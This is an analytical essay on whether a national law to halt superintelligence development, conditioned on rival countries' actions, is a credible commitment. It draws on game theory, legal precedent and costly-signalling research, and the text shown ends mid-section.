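# Whether a law conditioned on other countries' actions is a credible commitment or cheap talk

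## What a law conditioned on other states promises

A conditional law is a domestic statute whose restraint starts, continues or ends depending on what other states do. Such laws are old, and many cover routine matters. *Reciprocal and Retaliatory Legislation in the American States* (Starr, 1937) describes statutes under which one American state would recognise another's licences for a trade or profession if the other state did the same. Governments have since made conditional promises on much larger issues. In 2010 the European Union offered to raise its planned cut in carbon pollution from 20 to 30 percent if other countries also acted. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) counts more than 120 countries whose pledges under the Paris climate agreement depend explicitly on foreign money or effort. These are pledges, not statutes, but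 as with conditional laws, whoever makes them can usually revoke them.

A conditional law also appeals to people who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities across nearly all intellectual tasks) but don't want their own country to halt alone. Whether it can work depends on whether other countries see it as a credible commitment or only as a statement of what the current majority intends.

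### An invented halt law

Suppose that Country A leads the world in AI and that Countries B and C follow close behind. A's legislature passes a Halt Act. This is an AI halt law, a statute that forbids or suspends the development of the most advanced AI within a state's jurisdiction. (Sanders and Casar proposed a real one, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, to the US Congress in 2026.) Section 1 of A's act forbids anyone in A from developing superintelligence. Section 2 determines when the ban applies, and the legislature can write it in two basic ways.

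Country A's legislature can give a ban on developing superintelligence a start condition, so that it takes effect only once the government finds that countries B and C have each passed an equivalent ban. Until then, A's companies carry on as before. The legislature can instead write a release condition, so that the ban applies from the day of passage and lapses if the government finds that B or C is developing superintelligence. It can also use both, so that the ban takes effect only after both rivals join and ends if either defects.

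The choice between a start condition and a release condition determines who bears the risk. With a start condition, A gives up nothing until its rivals have acted, and until then they get only a statement from A. With a release condition, A immediately faces delayed products and idle research teams, and it may also notice a breach too late.

Small differences in wording can determine whether conditional bans ever take effect. If country A's ban starts only once country B has *passed* a ban, and B's starts only once A has passed one, both start when the second legislature passes its ban. If each starts only once the other is *in force*, neither ever starts.

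Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met. Starr noted that a reciprocal statute takes effect automatically on paper, but in practice officials often have to judge whether the other state has done its part, sometimes with considerable difficulty. Of 62 licensing provisions Starr examined, 48 required "equal standards" or something similar, and the licensing boards often disregarded small differences between states. A board that misjudges the skills of an embalmer trained in another state does limited harm. The officials who administer the Halt Act would have to decide whether B's ban, with its own definitions and inspectors, is equivalent to theirs, and whether a large computing project in C is the forbidden activity.

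### Why attach a condition at all

The simple alternative is an unconditional ban, but the usual objection is that A would stop while others continued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) favors a halt but says it must extend to all countries, because if only cautious actors stop, the rest will continue. People who worry more about national power raise a similar objection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reports their concern that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program.

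A condition partly meets this objection by tying A's restraint to everyone else's. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that reciprocal restraint is an answer only if each country can act in time when the other secretly advances. That gets harder as a pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing even while everybody complies. A secret project therefore needs less and less time to reach the frontier at which the others stopped. In one worked example in the paper, voluntary cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions about monitoring costs and national interests and is not a forecast. But the example does show that a release condition protects A only while A can still catch up after the condition is triggered.

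The other alternative is a treaty. All sides must agree on a text, sign it and ratify it, and any of these steps can fail. A conditional law needs none of them. Starr writes that a reciprocal statute "carries its own ratification in its own terms", whereas a compact between American states, which is in effect a treaty, requires negotiation. A's legislature can pass the Halt Act this week even if A's and B's diplomats are not talking. But B has not accepted A's definitions or promised A any inspections, and if A repeals the act, B has no treaty to invoke.

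A condition is not always worth having. Starr compared 22 licensed occupations across five northwestern states and found 30 cases in which a state recognised outside licences reciprocally, 34 in which it recognised them as a courtesy, asking nothing in return, and 26 in which the states had no arrangement. Recognising a neighbour's dentists is easy and may be useful whatever the neighbour does. A condition is worth having where restraint is burdensome and the value of that restraint depends on others joining.

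### The author can take it back

The legislature that passed the Halt Act can repeal it. Thomas Hobbes described the difficulty in 1651, writing that "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound" (quoted in Levinson 2011, *Parchment and Politics*). Vermeule and Posner (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, report that U.S. courts treat it as a principle of constitutional law that one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors, though they dispute that principle.

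Repeal is the most visible way out of such a law, but there are others. The executive might waive the law, if the text allows waivers, or might find on thin evidence that a release condition has been met. It might also leave the law on the books and not enforce it, as happened with the American law against TikTok. In 2024 Congress required the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or see it shut out of the country. The House voted 360 to 58 for the bill, the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously, and the possible fines for companies that kept serving the app reached as much as $850 billion. Yet *Lessons Learned From the TikTok Saga* (Rozenshtein 2025) recounts that successive executive orders left the law unenforced for more than nine months, and that Congress held no hearings on whether the orders were lawful. The Justice Department assured the technology companies in writing that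 enforcement would interfere with the president's core powers in national security and foreign affairs. A government that wanted to set aside an AI halt law could make that argument at least as easily, since such a law concerns foreign affairs.

Other states know this, and a country's own politicians sometimes remind them. In March 2015, while the Obama administration was negotiating over Iran's nuclear program, 47 Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that a future president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen" and that future Congresses could modify its terms at any time. A statute is harder to undo than an executive agreement because no president can repeal it alone, but future Congresses can also modify a statute at any time.

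### Legal force, cost and belief

Arguments about conditional laws often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the law legally binds the state that made it, whether that state would lose anything by breaking it, and whether foreigners believe the state will keep it.

The TikTok law had full legal force, but the executive could still ignore it with little political consequence. By contrast, no legal barrier protects Social Security, the American public pension, from repeal, but Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, describe how the program mobilised and empowered its defenders, which made attacking it politically dangerous.

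Within one government, one official can argue that a commitment is legally binding while another doubts that it will be kept. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, answered the senators that international law governs relations between states and that a later administration which revoked the deal would commit a "blatant violation" of it. In the same week, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said "Of course I am worried" and complained of American deceit. *GOP Letter and Responses*, a collection by the United States Institute of Peace, includes both replies. Both men could have been right, because Zarif was making a claim about legal force and Khamenei about what Iran should expect to happen.

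### The basic terms

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a commitment as a pledge to carry out or not carry out some action in the future, and calls it credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Game theorists use a stricter definition, which is more useful here. They call a commitment credible if others have reason to believe it because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. The timing matters most, because A's legislators may be sincere when they vote for the Halt Act, but five years later other people will hold their seats.

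Two quantities determine where that interest lies. Temptation is what a state gains by dropping its restraint while the others keep theirs. Revocation cost is everything a state loses by repealing, waiving or ignoring its own law while others still comply. It includes audience costs, the support or reputation a leader loses by breaking a public promise, and can include money, trade and allies. The Halt Act is a credible commitment if its revocation cost will exceed A's temptation when that temptation is greatest.

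With superintelligence, it is hard to estimate either the gain from breaking a promise or the resulting loss of reputation. Patell and Guest study a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, and conclude that the prospective gains might far exceed any ordinary loss of reputation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

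A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or breaking it. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a worker, Sally, who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happiest in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she would want the harder job whatever her ability, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from what she says. A state that announces a halt may be in either position. If A fears superintelligence more than coming second, it wants B to know the truth, but A would announce the same halt if it meant to cheat.

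A costly signal helps to distinguish a credible commitment from cheap talk, because others can infer something about the sender's intentions from the burden the sender accepts. Tying hands is a signal that burdens the sender only if the sender breaks the promise, and supporters of a conditional law usually hope the law will work this way.

Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than an ordinary law. One method is to add veto points, which are people or bodies that must agree to a change. Levinson and Sachs call such rules formal entrenchment and contrast them with functional entrenchment, in which the policy itself gives people a stake in its survival. Their example is a climate law that sets up tradeable emission permits and so creates interest groups that want the scheme to last. Levinson also distinguishes commitment, a deliberate effort to make a policy hard to change, from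 entrenchment, in which the policy is in fact hard to change, possibly by accident.

### Two promises in one law

Under an unconditional ban, A promises only that it will not develop superintelligence. Under the Halt Act, A promises both to stay restrained if B and C do and to resume development, or never stop, if they do not. B can disbelieve either promise, though discussions of credibility tend to focus on the promise of restraint.

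If B doubts that A will stay restrained, B has reason to keep a secret program in reserve, which may trigger the clause that releases A. If B instead doubts that A would resume, B can break its own ban and expect A to stay restrained. The second doubt is plausible. Levinson cites an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. A government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will build no dams or levees there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they are built, so they build them, and the government then builds the levees. The declaration fails because carrying it out would hurt the government that made it. The threat in the Halt Act may have the same defect. If A passed the law because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, B can see that answering its dangerous project with another would make A's own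 situation worse in at least one respect.

The two promises are also hard to believe together. The more A wants superintelligence for itself, the easier it is to believe that A would resume, and the harder it is to believe that A would hold back while B complies. Both are believable only if A prefers a shared halt to winning alone, and prefers racing to standing still while B races. Some governments may well have those preferences, but convincing a suspicious rival of this is harder, and the condition itself can add to the difficulty. Aklin and colleagues note that a conditional climate pledge may signal low or fragile domestic support for action.

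### What the evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence help in assessing a conditional law, and they answer different questions. Game theory can show what would follow from given incentives, such as how much a state must stand to lose by revoking the law to outweigh a given temptation to revoke it. It can't show how strong that temptation is, and nobody has measured it for superintelligence. Legal doctrine shows what courts would enforce, but little about whether other states would believe the commitment.

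Experiments show how people react to broken promises and conditional offers. Aklin and colleagues, for example, asked more than 10,000 people in major carbon-emitting countries about hypothetical climate pledges. These were members of the public, whereas officials with intelligence reports would judge A's Halt Act. Histories of conditional laws, and records of how often legislatures repeal what they pass, show what states did when the choice was real. But there are few cases, and none involved a prize like superintelligence. A law may also have survived only because nobody was much tempted to break it.

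## What game theory says about promises that can be withdrawn

A simple game shows how much a country that passes a conditional law must stand to lose before a rival has reason to trust the law. Countries A and B each choose to halt or to race towards superintelligence. Each gets 3 if both halt and 1 if both race. If only one halts, it gets 0 and the other gets T. These values are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

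| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

With T = 5 this is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If B halts, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by halting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. B's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both halted. A passes the Halt Act to move both countries from 1 to 3.

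### Power through fewer choices

The economist Thomas Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he kept seeing one idea at work during his five years on American foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states it this way: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

Thomas Schelling gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows the buyer's valuation, so he has no reason to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would refuse it. A seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

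Schelling also noted that the seller might escape the buyer's commitment by paying the third party to cancel the bet. The commitment therefore holds only as long as the third party refuses to release the buyer. A legislature that commits itself by statute can release itself by changing the law. In Schelling's example from American government, an executive whose negotiating position Congress has fixed by law can hold firm only if Congress evidently won't reconvene in time to change that law.

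In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes two ways for a government to make its word believable. It can make itself unable to do anything else, like an army that burns the bridge behind it, or it can arrange to suffer an overwhelming penalty if it goes back on its word. Passing a law doesn't make a government unable to change course, because the legislature can always meet again and repeal it. The Halt Act therefore has to rely on penalties, such as the audience costs its leaders would face at home.

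### Why the promise is harder than the threat

Game theorists would call A's undertaking to stay halted a promise and its undertaking to resume a threat. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent who acts against one's wishes and a promise as a pledge to benefit one who complies. A threat burdens its maker when it fails, because the maker then has to carry it out, whereas a promise burdens its maker when it works, because the maker then has to provide the benefit.

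In the game with T = 5, A's threat to race if B races is credible without enforcement, because A would get 1 by racing and 0 by halting. A's promise to halt if B halts is weak, because A would get 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it.

If A fears superintelligence enough to value a shared race at -10, its threat to resume becomes hard to believe, because A would rather stay halted alone and get 0. The threat would be believable only if A lost at least 10 by not resuming, and it is hard to imagine a legislature penalising its own government for not building superintelligence.

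A threat also depends on a promise. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, notes that a threat of pain works only if it comes with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that the pain won't come if the other side complies. If B expects A to race whether or not B halts, A's threat to race gives B no reason to halt.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) writes that a promise is required "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat". To show why a promise must be enforceable, he points out that a corporation's legal privileges include the right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. Schelling suggests defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it chooses. By that definition, the Halt Act is not yet a promise to B, because B can't enforce it and A can release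 itself.

The leading country may want to be bound for its own safety. Schelling considers a nation that others know is close to having an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon. That nation may have good reason to renounce the weapon, if it can do so believably, because otherwise an enemy might strike first in desperation.

### How large the revocation cost has to be

Suppose A passes the Halt Act, B reads it and decides whether to halt, and A then decides whether to keep its law. If the law binds A, B gets 3 from halting and 1 from racing, so it halts. If A can drop the law without penalty, B expects A to race once B has halted, because A would then get 5 from racing and only 3 from halting. Halting would leave B with 0, so B races, and the outcome is the same as it would be without the law.

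Now let A lose an amount R if it drops the law while B is complying. A gets 3 by keeping the law and T - R by dropping it, so it keeps the law if

R ≥ T - 3.

The right-hand side is the temptation. With T = 5, the required revocation cost is 2, though A is indifferent at exactly 2, so a slightly higher cost would be safer. Schelling works through a different payoff table in which a commitment also takes effect only above a threshold. A penalty below that threshold would only be a self-imposed loss, so the player avoids it. In the halt game, a revocation cost of 1.9 gains A nothing, while a cost of 2.1 changes B's decision and A never incurs it.

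This assumes that B knows A's payoffs. If B thinks A will keep its law with probability p, halting is worth 3p to B and racing is worth 1, so B halts if p is at least one third. This threshold is low because halting alone is only slightly worse for B than a race. If B expected A to dominate it after winning, and valued halting alone at -20, p would have to be at least 21/23, or about 91 percent. The same law could therefore be enough to make one rival halt but not a more vulnerable one.

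The condition in the law matters as much as the penalty for revoking it. Suppose A passes an unconditional ban with a revocation penalty of 2. B gets 3 from halting and 5 from racing while A halts, so it races. A then gets 0 if it keeps the ban and 1 - 2 = -1 if it revokes it, so it keeps the ban. Under a conditional law, B's racing releases A without penalty, A races too, and B gets only 1. The penalty therefore supports a mutual halt only if it applies when A drops the law while B is complying, and not when B is already racing.

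### Why a sincere legislature may still repeal

A legislature could pass the Halt Act sincerely and still repeal it once B had halted. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed how this can happen in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the source of the flood-plain example. They considered a government whose aims never change, which understands the effects of its actions and always chooses the best policy from that point on. It can still end up with worse results than a government that follows a fixed rule, because other people act early on what they expect it to do later. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

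Patents are one of Kydland and Prescott's examples. Before an invention exists, a government wants to promise inventors a patent to encourage research. Once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it. A government that decided afresh each time would deny the patent, and inventors who foresaw this would invent less.

The Halt Act has the same structure. On the day of the vote, A's best plan is to halt if B does, because 3 is better than 1. The promise is meant to persuade B to halt, but once B has halted, A gets 3 by halting and 5 by continuing. A can therefore have reason to break its promise even if its legislators were sincere and have not changed their minds about anything. An election in the meantime adds another reason for doubt. Kydland and Prescott argue for rules on the grounds that nothing induces later policymakers to consider how expectations about them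 shaped earlier decisions, not that policymakers are "stupid or evil".

They recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and want those rules to be slow and difficult to change except in emergencies. They suggest that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. A delay before repeal would also lower A's temptation to repeal a halt, since B could restart before A was free to race. The emergency exception is more worrying here than in monetary policy, because A's leaders could describe almost any advance abroad as an emergency.

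### A larger prize

T would rise to 50 if A came to believe that superintelligence would give it lasting economic and military dominance. For B to rely on the law, the loss A would face for revoking it would then have to rise from 2 to 47. B would still be comparing payoffs of 3 and 1, and a shared halt would still be worth only 2 more to A than a shared race. The required loss would be more than twenty times that difference.

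A law can also stop binding its author without anyone amending it. If A's legislature attaches a revocation cost of 10 when T is 5, the law is secure until T passes 13, after which A would gain by dropping it. B would have to judge how much A's government now expects to gain, which that government has an incentive to understate.

Schelling proposed dividing a large bargain into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, each may fear being the only one to pay. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. Splitting the halt game with T = 50 into ten equal rounds cuts the temptation in any single round to 4.7, so a loss of that size from revoking the promise would be enough to deter it. But the prize has to be divisible too. If A can reach superintelligence by racing for one round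 while the other side halts, it can take nearly all of the 50 at once, and dividing the agreement hardly helps.

### When a halt needs no penalty

When T = 2 and B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 2 by racing alone, so it prefers to halt. A government might have these payoffs if it thought building superintelligence was dangerous enough to spoil most of the benefit of winning. The formula gives a required penalty of -1, so no penalty is needed. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

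Mutual racing is still stable, because a state that expects the other to race gets 1 by racing and 0 by halting. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If A thinks B will halt with probability q, halting is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 - q), so A halts if q is at least one half. A joint halt is harder to reach with more countries, as *The Stag Hunt* also notes. If a halt succeeds only when both B and C join, and A believes they decide independently and are equally likely to halt, A halts only if it thinks each is at least 71 percent likely to do so.

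If B can see that A has stopped, A can go first, and B will stop too because a payoff of 3 is better than 2. Talk matters when a halt takes time to carry out or verify. The question is then whether A's announcement alone would be enough to get B to stop.

Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. With T = 5, "we will halt" fails both tests. A would race even if B believed the statement, and would want B to believe it whether or not it was true. With T = 2, the statement is self-committing, because a state that expects its rival to halt wants to halt as well. Talk might then be enough to move both countries from racing to halting.

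The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Applied to the halt game, his objection is that A wants B to halt whatever A itself does. B's halting raises A's payoff from 0 to 3 if A halts, and from 1 to 2 if A races. A would therefore announce a halt in either case, so B learns nothing from the announcement. Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to bring about cooperation.

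Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection on 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played for small sums and met a different partner in each of ten rounds. The study compared two games with slightly different payoffs. In one, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the partner did, as when T = 1 in the halt game. In the other, such a player earned more if the partner cooperated, as when T = 2, so Aumann's argument applied. Without communication, people behaved much the same in both games and mostly played safe.

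The researchers then let both players make non-binding announcements of their intentions before choosing. When both had announced the cooperative choice, players kept to it more than 96 percent of the time in the game that Aumann's argument does not cover, but less than half the time in the game that it does. Announcements still helped a little in that second game, raising the share of pairs who both cooperated from 5.5 to 18.5 percent, but they also raised the share in which only one player cooperated from 27 to 47 percent. Students playing for a few pounds are very different from governments, but the result is discouraging for a state that would rely on a friendly announcement, since it most wants to avoid halting alone.

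A law with a modest revocation cost could help even here. Suppose a government with T = 2 privately intends to race and passes a Halt Act only to mislead B. If B halts, the government revokes the law, races and gets 2 - R. Without the deception, both countries would race and it would get 1. Once R is above 1, deceiving B leaves the government worse off. So a revocation cost can make an honest government's announcement more informative, even if that government would stay halted without it.

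### What costless messages can convey

A government may also talk about facts that only it knows, such as how seriously it takes the danger. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) built the standard model of such messages. In Farrell and Rabin's account, the speaker knows a quantity t and wants the listener to believe it is t + b, where both sides know the bias b. The listener can't believe an exact claim, because the speaker would always add a little, but can believe a vague one if the only available exaggeration is too large to appeal to the speaker.

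Let t be the strictest limit on AI development that A could accept, spread evenly from 0 to 1. A wants B to overestimate t by a small amount, b, so that B will restrain itself more, but it doesn't want B to hold it to a limit far stricter than it can accept. If b is 0.1, A can usefully say either "low", meaning t is below 0.3, or "high", meaning t is above 0.3. B's best guesses are then the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If t is exactly 0.3, A would like B to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses. A therefore prefers to say "low" when t is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, so both messages are honest. As b grows, the messages have to become vaguer, and eventually they convey nothing.

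Talk can therefore convey some information about the terms of a halt, but much less about whether A will comply. In the halt game, A wants B to halt whatever the value of T, so a government with T = 50 would readily claim that its T was 2.

### When both laws are conditional

So far only A has passed a law. If B also passes one, the two laws can deadlock, like bans that each start only once the other is in force. Both countries comply with their laws if they both halt, but also if they both race, because then neither law's condition has been met.

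*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) describes a conditional commitment mechanism based on a compact among American states on electing the president. Each country passes a bill stating the least it will do for each level of effort by the others. The bill also commits the country to the largest set of actions compatible with everybody's conditions. In one example, country A offers one gigatonne of carbon cuts for every two gigatonnes cut worldwide, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each offer 8 if the world total reaches 30. Cuts of 10, 8, 8 and 8 meet all four conditions, so they become binding without a treaty. Cuts of zero would also meet the conditions, but the rule selects the larger outcome. The same rule selects halting when applied to two halt laws.

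Heitzig had earlier proved that when the commitments bind, and under certain assumptions about what countries want, no group of countries could all gain by jointly changing the mechanism's stable outcomes. In simulations of a simple climate game with binding commitments, learning software agents did significantly better with the mechanism than without negotiation, but did not reach the outcomes the theory predicts. Results from a fuller model of the climate and economy were mixed, and the team chose not to rely on them.

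The mechanism assumes that countries will comply, but whether they will is the question in dispute when judging credibility. Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations, and they write that if the bills bind only weakly, countries may need monitoring and sanctions, as with any treaty. With T = 5 and no revocation cost, the rule would oblige both A and B to halt, but each would still gain by ignoring it.

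Conflicting definitions are another hazard. If A's law recognises only a ban with foreign inspections, and B's law forbids foreign inspectors, each country has committed itself to terms that the other can't meet. Schelling warned that two sides can reach a stalemate when each commits itself before learning of the other's commitment. Dutta (2024), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models bargainers who can back down at a cost, and finds that they either agree at once or make incompatible demands and give way after a delay.

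Mutual conditions themselves impose one kind of penalty. Heitzig and colleagues count it as an advantage that a country in recession can amend its offer and everyone else's obligations will adjust automatically. In the halt game, if A openly repeals its law and B's ban lapses at the same moment, A gets 1 instead of 5, so it has no reason to repeal. A is still tempted to race secretly, or faster than B can respond. Suppose B takes a fraction f of the planned halt to notice and restart, and A's head start brings no further advantage after that. With T = 5, A gets 1 + 4f from cheating, which is more than the 3 it gets from complying only if f is above one half. With T = 50, A gets 1 + 49f, and cheating is better for A once f is above about 4 percent. In a ten-year halt, B would therefore have to notice and restart within roughly five months to remove A's incentive to cheat.

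## What kinds of cost a statute can attach to breaking a promise

In the halt game, a single number, R, stood for everything A would lose by revoking its law. Real losses differ in when a state bears them and whether it can avoid them by keeping its word, so some losses that look impressive when a law passes add nothing to R.

### Paying now, later or only for a breach

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back up their words. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's game models, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

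*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) separates two questions that this distinction combines: whether the state bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the state does afterwards. The possible answers give four kinds of cost, including installment costs, which the state bears later whatever it does, and reducible costs, which it bears now but can recover by doing what it said it would do.

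| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example from weapons policy | Example from an AI halt law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Spending floor time and favours to pass the law |
| Installment | Later | No | Guarding and maintaining the base | Paying a regulator's staff |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Losing prestige by abandoning an ally it publicly promised to defend | Rebuilding data centres it has shut down |
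| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which would reduce its losses in a war it threatens to fight | Depositing assets that it gets back if it keeps the halt |

Most real signals mix these kinds of cost. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base. Quek counts this as a reducible cost because it would have reduced casualties in a war without improving the chances of winning it.

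Quek also tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. Each person saw one kind, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out its threat. At the low level, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat no more believable than no cost did. With reducible costs, the average rating rose from 3.11 at no cost to 4.04 at the low cost and 4.95 at the high cost.

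That result is weaker evidence for reducible costs than it looks. A threat with no cost attached should be equally believable in both experiments, yet its average rating was 3.11 in the reducible-cost experiment and 4.45 in the tied-hands one, so the wording alone evidently made a large difference. At the high cost, the ratings were almost equal, at 4.95 and 4.91. The participants were also judging a threat, whereas a halt law mainly has to make a promise believable. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, treats these as different interactions because in reassurance states try to show that their goals are compatible.

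Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. They class public commitments to test AI models as tying hands and licensing requirements as sunk costs. Their installment costs include tools that account for how data centres use AI chips, and their reducible costs include investment in AI models whose workings people can understand. Chip accounting would suit a halt law particularly well because it would also help B see whether A was complying. The brief also warns that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and may not share their governments' aims. B might trust A's legislature and still worry that companies in A were preparing to restart.

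### What remains of each cost at repeal

In the halt game with T = 5, if B complies, A gets 3 by keeping its law and 5 by dropping it. If passing the law took political effort worth s, these payoffs become 3 - s and 5 - s. A still gains 2 by dropping the law because it can't recover the effort either way, so the effort does nothing to deter repeal.

A regulator's budget can even make repeal more attractive. If the regulator costs k and repeal closes it, A gets 3 - k by keeping the law and 5 by dropping it, so the temptation rises to 2 + k. Quek recognises that if a state might stop paying its installments, it may need to tie its hands in some other way to make them believable. Although its budget doesn't penalise repeal, a regulator is still worth having because its staff can catch violations and may lobby against repeal.

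The fines in a halt law deter companies from breaking the law while it is in force, but they don't deter repeal either, because they end when the legislature repeals the law. The same bill could also remove any clause that made the government pay for repealing it. The deterrent to repeal therefore has to come mostly from people the legislature doesn't control, such as voters, allies or whoever holds A's deposit.

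Shutting down computing power cannot make A's promise to halt credible without undermining its threat to resume if B breaks its own ban. A would have to pay some amount D to rebuild its data centres before it could race again, and its promise is credible only if D is at least 2. But A would also have to pay D if it resumed in response to B. It would then get 1 - D by racing and 0 by staying halted, so its threat is not credible if D is above 1. A conditional law needs a cost that A pays if it defects first but not if it is responding to B.

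An escrow arrangement, in which an independent third party holds the parties' assets, could make that distinction. Suppose A deposits assets worth E and gets them back if it keeps the halt or if B defects first. If B complies, A then gets 3 by keeping the law and 5 - E by dropping it, so a deposit of 2 is enough, and A's threat to resume if B defects is unaffected. The third party would have to judge who defected first, which may be hard when each accuses the other.

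### What the effort of passing a law reveals

The political effort of passing a law can't deter its repeal, but B may learn something from it about the people who passed the law. B might reason that no government would put so much effort into a law it meant to drop. That inference works only if a sincere government is willing to put more effort into the law than an insincere one.

In the simplest halt game, an insincere government gains more than a sincere one from getting B to halt. Suppose a sincere government has T = 2, an insincere one has T = 5, there is no revocation cost, and B will halt only if A passes the law. Getting B to halt raises the sincere government's payoff from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and the insincere government's from 1 to 5, a gain of 4. Any cost high enough to deter the insincere government would therefore also deter the sincere one.

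Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, explains when an up-front cost separates reliable states from unreliable ones. In Martin's model, a state bears a cost to join an institution such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and may later renege. The entry cost has to be less than a reliable state gains from cooperating, but more than an unreliable state gains from cheating, net of any penalty. If the cost is lower, unreliable states join too, and if it is higher, no state joins.

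A halt law could meet this condition if sincere governments were frightened enough of superintelligence. Suppose a sincere government thinks anyone's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, so it values any outcome in which B races at -10, whether or not it races too. A shared halt is then worth 13 more to it than B racing, while the insincere government still gains only 4 by deceiving B. A cost of 6 would therefore deter the insincere government but not the sincere one.

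Floor time and favours are unlikely to be worth much compared with the prize, but a year of real restraint might be, provided B could verify it. This is a reason to prefer a release condition to a start condition, because a release condition would require A to stop first.

B can also influence what A has to give up. Martin finds evidence that WTO members demanded more of applicants that could gain a lot by joining and then reneging. B could make similar demands through its start condition, by refusing to recognise A's law until A had closed certain data centres or made a deposit.

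### Promising not to use a decisive advantage

Patell and Guest apply the four kinds of cost to an American promise not to use powerful AI to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival. They assume that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, letting it get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. A country can make this promise and still build the AI. Their study explicitly excludes the option of not building superintelligence.

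The United States' promise faces two main difficulties. The first, the power-shift problem, is that the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now. Sums that seem large today might be trivial after AI has transformed the economy, and other countries might no longer be able to punish a state that dominated them. The second, the type-shift problem, is that governments change. New people take office, and the same people may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

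In their model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and an adversary can start a preventive war before the AI arrives. Sunk costs don't help the adversary tell the two types apart. The aggressive type expects to dominate afterwards, so it gains more from avoiding the war and will bear any sunk cost that the restrained type would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Fearon's leaders never bluff, but this aggressive government would, because once it had the advantage, it could exploit that advantage at almost no risk.

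Tying hands works in the model if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the aggressive government's gain from breaking it. Both types of government then make the promise and keep it, so the adversary doesn't need to know which type it faces. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could be that large. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

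Reducible costs have to meet the same threshold. Patell and Guest still consider them more promising, because the loss would be material and would not depend on how voters felt or on whether other countries still had influence. They see three difficulties with escrow:

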